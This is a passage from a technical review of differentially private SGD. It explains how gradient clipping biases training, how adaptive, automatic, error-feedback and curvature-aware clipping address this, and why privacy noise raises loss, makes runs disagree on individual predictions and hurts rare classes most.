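so only the product ηC matters. Halving C and doubling the learning rate η gives exactly the same update. Optimisers such as Adam, which divide each update by a running estimate of gradient size, cancel C almost entirely.

This coupling makes DP-SGD look very sensitive to C when the learning rate stays fixed. Bu and colleagues reproduced an ImageNet experiment in which accuracy fell from 45% at the best C to 31% at twice that value and 0.1% at four times that value. They note that accuracy collapses similarly without noise (σ = 0), so noise cannot be the only cause. Another likely cause is that the steps are too long.

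Small clipping thresholds often give the best results. According to Bu and colleagues, the leading private results for the language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa used C = 0.1, and those for ImageNet used C = 1. In text generation with GPT-2, clipping shortened every gradient at every step. In three sentence-classification tasks, it shortened about 20% to 60% of them. Trainers have to search over C and the learning rate η, which takes computation and uses up some of the privacy budget. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) still describes DP-SGD's performance as "notoriously sensitive" to C.

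Bu and colleagues remove C by replacing each gradient g with g / (‖g‖ + 0.01), where ‖g‖ is its length. The result is always shorter than 1, so σ and ε stay the same. Trainers then need to tune only the learning rate, which took about a fifth as much computation in the paper's tests.

Automatic clipping, which divides each gradient by its length plus a small constant, simplifies tuning but doesn't remove the bias. With a constant of 0.01, an estimate of the average of 0, 0 and 9 would settle at about 0.01, close to the median of 0 and far from the mean of 3. Bu and colleagues' proof of convergence assumes that individual gradients deviate symmetrically from their average. The method also nearly erases differences in length: a gradient of length 0.1 becomes 0.91 and one of length 10 becomes 0.999. *Differentially Private Learning with Per-Sample Adaptive Clipping* (2022) criticises the excessive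 weight this gives small gradients and proposes a different weighting. Its bound on the remaining error is lower but still not zero.

### Adaptive thresholds

Gradient lengths change during training, so a clipping threshold that suits the first steps may not suit later ones. In *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019) adjust the threshold C to follow a chosen quantile of the lengths, such as the median. They developed the method for federated learning, in which each user's device trains on its own data and sends back a model update. The server clips whole updates, so the guarantee protects users rather than single examples.

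In each round, every device also reports whether its update was shorter than the clipping threshold C. The server adds noise to the count of shorter updates and computes their share b. It then multiplies C by exp(−0.2 × (b − 0.5)), which moves C toward the median update length. If every update is longer than C, b is about 0 and C rises by about 10% per round, so it grows tenfold in about 25 rounds. With 100 devices per round and an overall σ of 1, adding the count while keeping the same privacy guarantee requires only 0.5% more noise on the updates. On five of six tasks, clipping at the median did as well as the best fixed threshold, which had to be found by search.

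Setting the clipping threshold C to the median gradient length does not remove the bias. For the data points 0, 0 and 9, that median is the distance from w to 0, so the clipped gradients are w, w and −w, and training moves w to 0. The noise shrinks along with C, so repeated runs would agree on 0 instead of the correct answer, 3.

Shulgin and Richtárik (2024) prove in *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* that clipping at any fixed quantile can leave a bias that no step size removes. They also give a schedule that removes it in non-private training. When the gradients have finite variance, the learning rate at step t falls as t^(−2/3), and the share of gradients that are clipped falls as t^(−1/3). With this schedule, the bound on the average squared gradient after T steps falls as T^(−1/3), which is slower than the T^(−1/2) of ordinary SGD. Their analysis assumes that the exact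 quantile is known at every step.

*Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a higher quantile also means more noise in private training. Choosing a quantile therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing C. *Privately Clipping Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) reports that the best quantile varies widely between heavy-tailed datasets and that no single quantile works well in general.

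### Error feedback

*Differentially Private SGD without Clipping Bias* (Zhang, Bu and colleagues, 2023) addresses the bias with an algorithm called DiceSGD, which keeps a running record e of what clipping has removed and adds it back later.

1. Clip the examples' gradients and average them.
2. Clip e to a second threshold and add it to the average.
3. Add noise and update the weights.
4. Add the unclipped average gradient to e, and subtract the result of step 2.

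In the example, the clipped gradients at w = 3 with C = 1 average 1/3, so the update is zero apart from noise if e is −1/3. The unclipped gradients average zero there, so e does not change and training can stay at the correct answer. It cannot stay at any other w, because the true gradient there is not zero and e would keep changing by that amount.

This correction requires more noise than DP-SGD, by a constant factor that depends on the second threshold. The record e is computed from raw gradients and no noise is added to it, so the privacy guarantee holds only if e stays secret. Storing e takes as much memory as storing the model's weights. The proofs assume that gradients and their deviations are bounded, although the thresholds can be chosen without knowing the bounds.

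Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models with an Adam-type optimiser and C = 1. For text generation with GPT-2, the table reports BLEU scores, which measure overlap with reference texts.

| Task | ε | DP-SGD | DiceSGD | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 2 | 95.2% | 97.4% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 2 | 79.0% | 86.3% | 92.0% |
| GPT-2 text generation, BLEU | 8 | 56.8 | 62.6 | 70.4 |

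DiceSGD closed roughly half of the gap to non-private training. With C = 0.1, the two methods' accuracies on the image tasks changed by less than one percentage point, which fits the finding that Adam-type optimisers largely cancel the effect of C. The developers ran these comparisons themselves and reported no spread across runs, so independent benchmark tests of clipping variants are stronger evidence.

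### Curvature-aware clipping

Standard clipping applies the same limit in every direction, even though some weights typically have much larger gradients than others. AdaClip (2019) adjusts for this. *DP-MacAdam* (2026) describes it as subtracting a running mean from each gradient entry, dividing by a running scale, clipping the result to length 1, adding noise and reversing the transformation. This reduces the total noise, especially in large models. *Privately Clipping Heavy-Tailed Data* objects that tracking these statistics uses up privacy budget and adds settings that practitioners tune without privacy.

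*Curvature-Aware Clipping* (Xu, Ranbaduge and colleagues, 2026) keeps the total noise variance the same as in DP-SGD and uses the rescaling to reduce bias. Weights with larger typical gradients are clipped at a higher threshold but also get more noise. Suppose a model has two weights with typical gradient entries of 1 and 0.1. A gradient along the first weight can reach 1.35C before clipping, and one along the second can reach 0.43C. The standard deviations of the noise change by the same factors, so the total variance stays the same.

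The method estimates typical gradient sizes from the noisy gradients of earlier steps and corrects for the known noise level. This is post-processing, so it uses no extra privacy budget.

The method had the highest average accuracy on all nine image and language tasks that Xu and colleagues tested, but its gains over DP-SGD were small, ranging from 0.06 percentage points on spotting duplicate questions to 1.3 points on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The gains on the four language tasks were no larger than the variation between runs, while the gain on ImageNette was about twice the variation.

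The formula minimises an upper bound on the bias rather than the bias itself, and the convergence guarantee still contains a clipping term that does not shrink with more training steps. The practical version also treats each weight separately, so it ignores correlations between the weights' gradients.

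## Why the same noise lowers accuracy and makes runs differ

The noise in DP-SGD pushes the weights in random directions, whereas clipping bias pushes them towards a particular wrong answer. The loss rises on every side of its minimum, so the noise makes the model worse whether a weight ends up too high or too low. Repeated runs end up on different sides of the minimum, so they also differ. For a simple enough loss, the size of both effects can be worked out by hand.

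### One weight

Take a model with a single weight w and the loss hw²/2. The best value of w is 0, and the curvature h measures how steeply the loss rises around it. The gradient is hw. Assume that clipping leaves the gradients alone, and write s = σC/B for the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged gradient. One step of training is then

new w = (1 − ηh) × w − ηs × (a standard Gaussian draw)

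The factor 1 − ηh pulls w towards 0, and the noise knocks it away again. After enough steps, w has forgotten its starting point and the two effects balance. Let V be the variance of w across repeated runs. One step turns V into (1 − ηh)²V + η²s², and V stops changing when

V = ηs² / (h(2 − ηh)) ≈ ηs²/(2h)

The approximation holds when ηh is small. Since w averages 0 across runs, the average of w² is V, and the expected extra loss is

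hV/2 ≈ ηs²/4

With h = 1, η = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the exact variance is 0.0132, so a typical run ends about 0.11 away from the best weight and the average extra loss is 0.0066. Doubling s doubles the typical distance to 0.23 and quadruples the extra loss to 0.026.

In this model, the extra loss is the variance between runs multiplied by h/2, where h is the curvature, so neither can be removed without the other. The curvature cancels out of the extra loss because on a flatter loss the weight moves further from the minimum, but the same distance adds less loss.

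A smaller learning rate η reduces both effects but slows training, because the starting error takes about 1/(ηh) steps to shrink to a third. Those extra steps also need more noise at a fixed ε. Putting the scaling rule for σ into the formula gives

extra loss ≈ ηT × C² log(1/δ) / (2N²ε²)

Only the product ηT appears, so halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps T changes nothing.

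### Many weights

A quadratic loss in d weights splits into d separate one-weight problems when the axes are rotated to align with its curvature. The Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation s in every direction, so each problem adds ηs²/4 to the average loss, for a total of d × ηs²/4.

The extra loss in a single run varies around that average. In each direction, w² equals V times the square of a standard Gaussian draw. That square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the extra loss from one direction has a standard deviation of √2 times its mean. Over d independent directions the variances add, so the total extra loss has a standard deviation of √(2d) × ηs²/4.

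| Directions (d) | Mean extra loss, in units of ηs²/4 | Standard deviation between runs, same units | Spread as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 141% |
| 100 | 100 | 14 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 141 | 1.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,414 | 0.14% |

For the model with one million weights, σ = 3 and a batch of 4,096, s is 0.00073. At a learning rate of 1, the extra loss would be about 0.13, with a spread between runs of only 0.0002. At σ = 12, which lowers ε from 1.95 to 0.48, the extra loss would be about 2.1, with a spread of 0.003. Every run would be much worse, and by almost the same amount. A small spread in accuracy between runs is therefore no evidence that the noise has done little harm to accuracy.

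Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) find the same dependence on η and d for linear regression with Gaussian inputs in *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning*. The long-run extra loss from the privacy noise is proportional to the learning rate η, the number of weights d and the noise variance, with upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant.

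Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, study linear models that minimise squared error, with large and similar numbers of examples and weights. They prove that, with very high probability, the loss of a single run stays close to one fixed curve throughout training, so the losses of different runs cluster together. The gap between a run's loss and the curve shrinks at nearly the rate 1/√d as the number of weights, d, grows.

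The predicted loss curve is the sum of the loss of noise-free training, a contribution from the random choice of examples and a contribution from the privacy noise. The sampling contribution grows with the current loss, so privacy noise also increases the sampling noise by raising the loss. In simulations with 1,000 weights and 1,500 examples, single runs followed the predicted curves closely at three noise levels, and the loss levelled off at a higher value when there was more noise. The analysis covers one pass over the data without clipping.

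### Smaller budgets

For a fixed number of steps and batch size, the noise scale s is roughly proportional to 1/ε. The variance of each weight across runs and the expected extra loss are both proportional to s², so they grow roughly as 1/ε², and halving ε makes each about four times as large.

*Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini et al., 2026) extends the 1/ε² scaling beyond quadratic losses. The paper approximates training by a continuous random process and assumes that the loss is smooth and satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which means that the gradient is small only when the loss is close to its minimum. With all training settings fixed, the bound on the loss has a term that decays at a rate independent of ε and a floor that grows as 1/ε² when ε is small. The scaling is the same whether clipping shortens every gradient or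 none.

For a quadratic loss without clipping, they also derive a long-run variance of η(v/B + s²)/(2h) for each weight, where v is the variance of a single example's gradient in that direction. The v/B term adds sampling noise to the formula above. When ε is large enough for v/B to dominate s², increasing ε further hardly reduces this variance.

Adaptive optimisers such as Adam respond differently to the noise. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues analyse a simpler stand-in, DP-SignSGD, which looks only at the sign of each entry of the noisy gradient and moves every weight by exactly η. In the one-weight model, when the noise is much larger than the gradient, the sign is right only slightly more often than it is wrong. The average pull towards the minimum is then about 0.8ηhw/s per step, while the random part of each step has size η however large s is. Balancing the two gives

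V ≈ 0.63ηs/h  and  extra loss ≈ 0.31ηs

The extra loss now grows with s instead of s², so the floor scales as 1/ε. But the pull towards the minimum weakens as s grows, and training speed falls in proportion to ε. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues prove both statements for their wider class of losses. In logistic regression on the text datasets IMDB and Stack Overflow, the final loss scaled as 1/ε² for DP-SGD and 1/ε for DP-SignSGD, and a private version of Adam behaved like DP-SignSGD.

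This advantage largely disappears if the trainer retunes the learning rate for each ε. The best learning rate for DP-SGD shrinks in proportion to ε, which turns the 1/ε² in ηs² into 1/ε, whereas the best rate for DP-SignSGD barely depends on ε. With this tuning, both methods' bounds are of the same order. In the experiments, DP-SGD did much worse at small ε when the search grid didn't include a low enough learning rate, and a wider grid closed the gap. A learning rate that still works at a new ε saves computation and privacy budget because the trainer doesn't have to search again.

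### Lower bounds for any private method

Some of this loss is unavoidable. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, prove lower bounds for every (ε, δ)-private algorithm, not only for those that add noise to gradients. They assume that no example's gradient is longer than 1, that the weights stay in a ball of radius 1 and that δ is much smaller than 1/N. For any such algorithm, some dataset exists on which, with probability at least 1/3, the average loss exceeds its minimum by at least the order of

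- √d/(Nε) when the loss is convex
- d/(N²ε²) when the loss is also strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never falls below a fixed positive value

Both bounds stop growing once they reach the order of 1, because the extra loss cannot be larger than that under these assumptions.

The hard case for the strongly convex bound is computing an average. Each record is a list of d attributes, each equal to 1/√d or −1/√d, and the loss is half the squared distance between the weights and the record. The best weights are the mean of the records, and the extra loss from any other weights is half their squared distance from that mean. A private algorithm whose extra loss was below the bound would estimate the averages of the d attributes more precisely than earlier work on private statistics allows.

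In the quadratic model, training has to run until ηT is a few times 1/h for the starting weights to have little effect. If ηT = 5/h, the total extra loss is about 2.5 × dC² log(1/δ)/(hN²ε²), which depends on d, N and ε in the same way as the strongly convex bound. Bassily and colleagues show more generally that noisy SGD matches both bounds up to logarithmic factors, so no redesign of the algorithm can do much better on the worst dataset.

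Real datasets may be much easier than the worst case, so better accuracy may be possible. Choquette-Choo and colleagues show that independent noise adds avoidable loss in linear regression when a few directions carry most of the variation. In directions where the loss is nearly flat, the gradient is too weak to undo earlier noise, so the noise accumulates. The researchers correlate the noise across steps so that each draw partly cancels earlier ones. This requires a larger σ for the same guarantee, but the extra loss still falls from the order of ηd to about η² times an "effective dimension", up to logarithmic factors. The effective dimension is the sum of the curvatures divided by the largest curvature, and it can be far smaller than d.

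*Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) proves a lower bound for DP-SGD itself in linear regression, with a privacy term that grows with the dimension d. The paper proposes training a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another model's weights, and shows that this can do substantially better than DP-SGD in some high-dimensional settings.

More data also helps, and at some point the privacy noise stops mattering. Xia, Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, study the average of the weights over all steps of training, for strongly convex losses. In one direction with curvature h, their variance formula has three parts:

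- v/(h²N), because the dataset is a finite sample
- v/(h²BT), because each batch is a random draw from it
- s²/(h²T), because of the privacy noise

The finite-data part is identical in every run on the same data, so only the other two parts make runs differ. With the scaling rule for σ, the privacy part becomes 2C² log(1/δ)/(h²N²ε²), which falls as 1/N², while the finite-data part falls as 1/N. Xia and colleagues prove that with enough data and enough steps, the private estimate becomes as precise as the ordinary one at any fixed ε.

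Models with more weights need more data to keep the privacy part small relative to the finite-data part. If the gradients have length about C and spread evenly over d directions, one per weight, then v = C²/d, and the privacy part is 2d log(1/δ)/(Nε²) times the finite-data part. For 409,600 examples, ε = 1.95 and δ = 10⁻⁷, that ratio is about 0.02 with 1,000 weights and 21 with one million.

### Where the quadratic model breaks down

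The formulas assume that training has run long enough for the variance to settle in every direction. After T steps, the variance in one direction is only ηs²/(2h) × (1 − e^(−2hηT)). With η = 0.1 and T = 1,000, a direction with curvature 0.001 has reached 18% of its final variance. Directions like this add little noise to the loss, though the model has also learned little along them. The number of directions that contribute substantially to the noise can therefore be far below the number of weights. If only 50 do, the spread between runs is 20% of the mean extra loss rather than 0.14%.

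Neural networks also have non-convex losses with many minima. Noise early in training can send two runs towards different minima, and the variance around one minimum does not measure how far apart the runs end up. The runs can differ more in their weights than in their behaviour, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions.

Exact theory is still far from covering such cases. *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime* (2024) gives precise results for noisy SGD only when the number of steps stays constant as the data and the model grow, and its method does not cover standard logistic regression.

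Loss can rise a lot without lowering accuracy, because accuracy changes only when an example's score crosses the decision threshold. As 1/ε² grows, accuracy eventually levels off near that of a model that has learned nothing.

### From weights to individual decisions

A person affected by a model cares about its prediction for them, which the spread in the loss doesn't measure. Kulynych and colleagues derive an exact formula for the disagreement between runs on a single input under a simpler private method, output perturbation. The trainer fits a logistic regression model as usual, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to each weight before releasing the model.

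A logistic regression model multiplies each feature of the input x by its weight and adds up the products. Call this sum the margin. The model answers "yes" if the margin is positive. Adding noise to the weights changes the margin by a sum of independent Gaussian terms, one for each feature, with standard deviations τ|x₁|, τ|x₂| and so on. Variances add, so the total change has standard deviation τ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input. The noisy margin is positive with probability

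p = Φ(margin / (‖x‖ × τ))

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw is below a. The disagreement is 4p(1 − p). For an input with margin 1 and length 1, noise of τ = 0.5 gives p = Φ(2) ≈ 0.977 and a disagreement of 0.09. With τ = 2, p falls to Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69 and the disagreement rises to 0.85.

| Margin (length 1) | Probability of "yes" given by the model without noise | Disagreement, τ = 0.5 | Disagreement, τ = 1 | Disagreement, τ = 2 |
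|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

If one record can move the finished weights by at most 0.2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard formula for Gaussian noise gives τ ≈ 0.97/ε. The three noise levels then correspond to ε of about 2, 1 and 0.5.

A confident prediction can still vary between runs, because the formula divides the margin by the input's length. For an input with margin 3 and length 6, the noise-free model predicts "yes" with 95% probability, but at τ = 1 the input's disagreement is 0.85.

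No such formula exists yet for DP-SGD, although the quadratic model suggests a rough counterpart. Around a minimum, the weight in direction i has variance ηs²/(2hᵢ) between runs, so the margin has a standard deviation of about √(sum of xᵢ² × ηs²/(2hᵢ)), which replaces ‖x‖ × τ. With η = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the noise adds about 0.006 to the expected loss both in a direction with curvature 1 and in one with curvature 0.01. But for an input of length 1 and margin 1, disagreement is practically zero if the input lies along the steep direction and about 0.60 if it lies along the flat one. The training data constrain the model least in flat directions, so the noise affects predictions on unusual inputs most.

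Two runs can have the same accuracy and still disagree about many individuals, because accuracy measures how many decisions are correct, not who received them. Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants. Every run decides 900 clear cases correctly and in effect tosses a coin for each of the other 100. If the tosses are independent, each run gets about 950 decisions right, give or take 5, so its accuracy is close to 95%. Yet any two runs disagree about roughly 50 people. In a real model, nearly identical applicants get the same answer as each other in almost every run, so the tosses are not independent and accuracy varies somewhat more.

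Kulynych and colleagues trained models on a simulated dataset with two features, using a method that adds noise to the training objective. Models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the best non-private model could still have a disagreement of 0.8 on some inputs. Among models with similar accuracy, the disagreement also depended on ε. An algorithm that improves accuracy at the same ε will therefore not necessarily make individual decisions more stable.

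## Why rare classes are lost first

DP-SGD usually reduces accuracy more on rare classes than on common ones. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) documented this pattern for images, tweets and next-word prediction. Classes on which the non-private model was already inaccurate tended to lose the most, which the paper calls "the poor become poorer". Noise and clipping both contribute to these losses, which are hard to see in overall accuracy.

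### What a constant answer already scores

Data with 3% positives has an imbalance ratio r of about 32. *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues, 2024) reports this share of positives for spam on Twitter in 2009. For such data, the table compares a coin flip with a constant predictor, which answers "no" and forecasts a 3% chance of "yes" for every input.

| Measure | Constant predictor | Coin flip |
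|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% | 50% |
| Recall on positives | 0% | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Log loss | 0.135 | 0.693 |

Log loss is the average of −log(probability the model gave to the true answer), so lower is better. For the constant 3% forecast it is −0.03 × log 0.03 − 0.97 × log 0.97 ≈ 0.135. A private model with a log loss of 0.2 does better than the coin flip but worse than the constant forecast, which ignores the inputs.

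If a private model does no better than the constant predictor on any metric, there is no evidence that it learned anything from the inputs. An AUC reliably above 0.5 is the clearest evidence that it did, because knowing only the base rate cannot raise AUC above 0.5.

### Fewer examples against the same noise

A batch of 500 contains about 15 positives. With C = 1, their clipped gradients add up to a vector of length at most 15, and only if they all point the same way. In a balanced batch, the 250 positives could add up to a length of 250. The noise is the same in both cases because it depends only on σ, C and the number of weights. With σ = 3 and 10,000 weights, its length is about 300, which is 20 times the positives' maximum in the imbalanced batch and 1.2 times their maximum in the balanced one.

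Random sampling makes the problem worse for very rare classes. If only 0.1% of the data are positive, a batch of 500 contains no positive examples about 61% of the time, and training steps on those batches add noise to the weights without any signal from the class.

Signal accumulates faster than noise over many steps, so the total matters more than any one batch. Applying the scaling rule for σ to a class with n₁ examples gives

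accumulated signal / accumulated noise ≤ n₁ × ε / √(2d log(1/δ))

For the dataset of 409,600 examples, with one million weights, ε = 1.95 and δ = 10⁻⁷, the signal-to-noise ratio is at most about 4 for a class with 3% of the examples and 136 for the other 97%. The actual ratios are lower because gradients within a class are only partly aligned. If the rare class's average gradient had a tenth of the maximum length, the class would have less than half as much signal as noise.

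The limit depends on the number of positives, not their share, so ten times as much data with the same 3% of positives raises it tenfold. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) explains why drawing the positives more often does not raise the limit. At a fixed privacy budget and noise level, a higher sampling rate requires a lower clipping threshold. Over many steps the two changes cancel, so a group's largest possible contribution per step is proportional to its size.

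### How clipping lowers the predicted base rate

Clipping bias is easy to work out for logistic regression. Suppose every input x has norm 5, counting the constant entry of 1 for the intercept, and the clipping threshold C is 1. The gradient for one example is (p − y) × x, where p is the predicted probability of "yes" and y is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. Assume the other features average out, so only the intercept matters and p is the same for every example.

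Without clipping, training settles where the positives' upward pull on the intercept balances the negatives' downward pull:

0.97 × p = 0.03 × (1 − p)

The solution is p = 3%, the true base rate. At that point a positive's gradient has length 5 × 0.97 = 4.85 and a negative's has length 5 × 0.03 = 0.15. Clipping shortens the positive's gradient to 1 and leaves the negative's unchanged. In a batch of 500 with 15 positives, the gradient lengths in each class add up to about 73 before clipping. Clipping cuts the positives' total to 15, while the negatives' total stays at 73.

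Each clipped positive now pulls the intercept with a force of 1/5, so the balance becomes

0.97 × p = 0.03 × 0.2

which gives p ≈ 0.6%. The model underestimates the frequency of positives by a factor of five, and longer training does not correct it. Its log loss is 0.159, which is worse than the 0.135 of an honest constant forecast. With C = 0.1, the same calculation gives about 0.06%.

In log odds, the intercept falls from −3.5 to −5.1. If the other weights stayed the same, an input whose probability should be 50% would get about 17% and be classified as negative at the usual threshold of 0.5. AUC would not change, and a lower threshold could correct the classifications.

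A private model can also learn that "no" is common long before it learns which inputs should get a "yes". If all weights start at zero, p is 0.5 and every gradient has length 2.5, so clipping shortens them all to 1. In a batch of 500, the negatives pull the intercept down by 97 and the positives pull it up by 3. The net pull of 94 far exceeds the noise on that weight, which has a standard deviation of 3 when σ = 3.

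Huang and Xie (2025), in *Steps Adaptive Decay DPSGD*, attribute poor results on a set of skin-lesion images, most of them ordinary moles, to the same mechanism. To counter it, they start training with a higher clipping threshold and less noise, then gradually lower the threshold and increase the noise.

A low threshold may be the wrong choice at strong privacy for this reason. In the example with the numbers 0, 0 and 9, more noise favoured a smaller C. Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, found the opposite when fine-tuning pretrained models, including on a scene-recognition dataset with 397 classes of very unequal size. Stronger privacy often favoured a larger C. They derive the threshold that minimises the error of a single noisy gradient. It equals either the length of one of the gradients or

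C* = (N · G) / (N · N + σ²d)

where G is the sum of the gradients that clipping shortens, N is the sum of the same gradients scaled to length 1, and d is the number of weights. More noise directly lowers C*. But more noise also leaves the model fitting the data less well, so its gradients stay longer, which raises G and with it C*. Rehn and colleagues describe clipping as a form of re-weighting in which a small C favours easy examples and the classes they dominate.

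### Why class weights are partly undone

The usual remedy for imbalance is to multiply each example's loss by a weight that is larger for rare classes. Rosenblatt and colleagues prove that DP-SGD keeps its guarantee under such weights, because clipping comes afterwards and still limits every gradient to a length of at most C. For the same reason, a larger weight has no effect on a rare-class example whose gradient is already longer than C. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues warn that "the clipping may undo this weighting".

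The figures below show the size of the effect in the logistic regression example. They are derived from that simplified model, not from experiments. In the last four rows, the weights make the two classes count equally, so training without clipping would settle at p = 50%.

| Weight on positives | Weight on negatives | p without clipping | p with C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 32.3 | 1 | 50% | 0.6% |
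| 16.7 | 0.52 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.031 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.012 | 50% | 50% |

Weighting only the positives has no effect. The third row uses the common "balanced" weights, where each class's weight is one divided by the product of the number of classes and that class's share of the examples. These weights double p only because they shrink the negatives' gradients.

In the last row, all gradients are small enough to avoid clipping at p = 50%, which restores the balance by discarding signal from the majority. At that point the 485 negatives in a batch contribute gradients with a total length of 15, the same as the 15 positives, while the noise is as large as before. Tuning the weights and C together can remove the distortion of the base rate, but the number of rare-class examples still limits that class's signal.

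Applying the class weights after clipping would preserve them, but one positive example could then shift the gradient sum by 32.3 × C, and the noise on every model parameter would have to grow by the same factor to keep the same privacy guarantee.

Copying the positives until the classes are equal is no better. Rosenblatt and colleagues show that this multiplies the privacy loss by the number of copies. At 3% positives, their formula turns ε = 1 into ε = 33. SMOTE, a popular method that creates new positives by interpolating between neighbouring ones, is worse because one record can influence many synthetic ones. In their example with 25 features, a nominal ε of 1 becomes 213. These are upper bounds on the privacy loss, but a trainer who wants a valid guarantee has to account for them.

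### How error grows with imbalance

Rosenblatt and colleagues also calculate the effect of class imbalance on error, exactly enough to separate sampling error from privacy error. Their setting is much simpler than DP-SGD. Each record is a single number drawn from its class's bell curve, and the two classes' curves have different means but the same standard deviation v. The best classifier labels a record "yes" if it lies above the midpoint between the means. The private version clips each number to lie between −R and R, averages each class, adds Gaussian noise to both averages, and uses the midpoint of the noisy averages as its threshold.

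With n₀ negatives and an imbalance ratio of r, the error in the midpoint is, with high probability, at most a constant times

√( v²(1 + r)/n₀ + 2R² log(1.25/δ) × (1 + r²)/(n₀²ε²) )

The first term comes from sampling and the second from privacy. With n₀ fixed, the sampling error grows as √r and the privacy error as r. The positives' average is taken over n₀/r records, so one record can move it r times as far as it could move the average of a balanced class, and the noise has to grow by the same factor. Going from balanced classes to 3% positives multiplies the sampling term by about 4 and the privacy term by about 23.

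Rosenblatt and colleagues also prove that no estimator can avoid the √r growth from sampling. Their lower bound has no privacy term, so it does not show that the linear growth is unavoidable.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, reach a similar dependence for DP-SGD itself. They study a small convolutional network on artificial data in which each input has one patch containing a feature of its class and another containing random noise. Their upper bound on the test loss for a group of inputs has a privacy term proportional to

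1 / (share of the data × clipping factor × feature-to-noise ratio)

The clipping factor is C divided by the typical size of an input, and the feature-to-noise ratio is the length of the feature divided by the standard deviation of the privacy noise. A group can do badly because it is small, because clipping shortens its gradients more, or because its features are weak relative to the noise. With two classes, one divided by the rare class's share is 1 + r, where r is the imbalance ratio, so the privacy term grows linearly with r here too.

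Xu and Chen's lower bound on the expected loss also has a privacy term that is inversely proportional to the share. The bound subtracts a term that shrinks only as 1/√N, so it is weak for small datasets. Both bounds assume that each batch contains at least a fixed fraction of the data and that features are much stronger than the noise. The proofs do not cover noise heavy enough to make a class disappear completely.

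Xu and Chen trained networks on handwritten digits at ε = 3, varying the number of fives and keeping 3,000 examples of every other digit. The networks recognised 97% of fives when trained on 3,000 of them, 93% with 500 and 71% with 100. Xu and Chen do not report non-private accuracy for the same class sizes, so some of the drop may come from having fewer examples.

Size is not the whole explanation. Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, approximate the extra loss that one step of DP-SGD causes for a group and split it into two parts. The clipping part measures how much less the clipped average gradient reduces the group's loss than the true average would. The noise part is

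η²s²/2 × (total curvature of the group's loss)

where η is the learning rate, s is the noise in each weight's averaged gradient, and the total runs over all weights. In logistic regression, an input's curvature is proportional to ‖x‖² × p(1 − p). It is large for long inputs and for those near the decision boundary, where a small change in the weights can reverse the answer.

Tran and colleagues conclude from experiments on tabular data that group size "may not play a prime role" compared with gradient length. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) also warns that clipping bias depends on more than group size. Both findings are consistent with the calculations for rare classes. Tran and colleagues compare groups such as men and women, which contain both labels, whereas examples with a rare label have long gradients because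 the model learns to predict the common one.

Their theorem about when clipping harms one group more than another is also of little use for rare classes. It gives a sufficient condition, which for a group with 3% of the data requires an average gradient more than 80 times as long as the other group's. In the logistic regression example, the positives' gradients are only about 32 times as long, yet clipping clearly harms them.

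### Rare classes also learn more slowly

Many tasks have a long tail of rare classes instead of a single one. In language modelling, where each possible next word is a class, a few words are very common and most are rare. *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance* (Tang, Zhiyanov and Lécuyer, 2025) analyses a linear model with a separate set of weights for each class. Once the model correctly classifies a class's examples with reasonable confidence, the gradient and curvature for that class's weights are roughly proportional to the class's share of the data.

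This makes the problem ill-conditioned, so no single learning rate suits every direction. A rate low enough to be safe for the common classes, where the curvature is high, moves the rare classes' weights very slowly, while a rate high enough for the rare classes makes the common classes' weights overshoot. Privacy noise has mean zero, so it does not change this mismatch. Clipping does not remove it either, because gradients from the same class point in similar directions, so their sum still grows in proportion to the number of examples.

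In the quadratic model, the long-run variance of a weight is inversely proportional to its curvature. If a class has a tenth as many examples, its weights should eventually have about ten times the variance between runs. They also take about ten times as many steps to reach that variance.

Adam normally helps rare classes because its rescaling enlarges their steps. In private training, the noise inflates Adam's estimate of gradient size by about the same amount for every weight, so this benefit mostly disappears. The variant DP-AdamBC subtracts the known noise variance from the estimate, which does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

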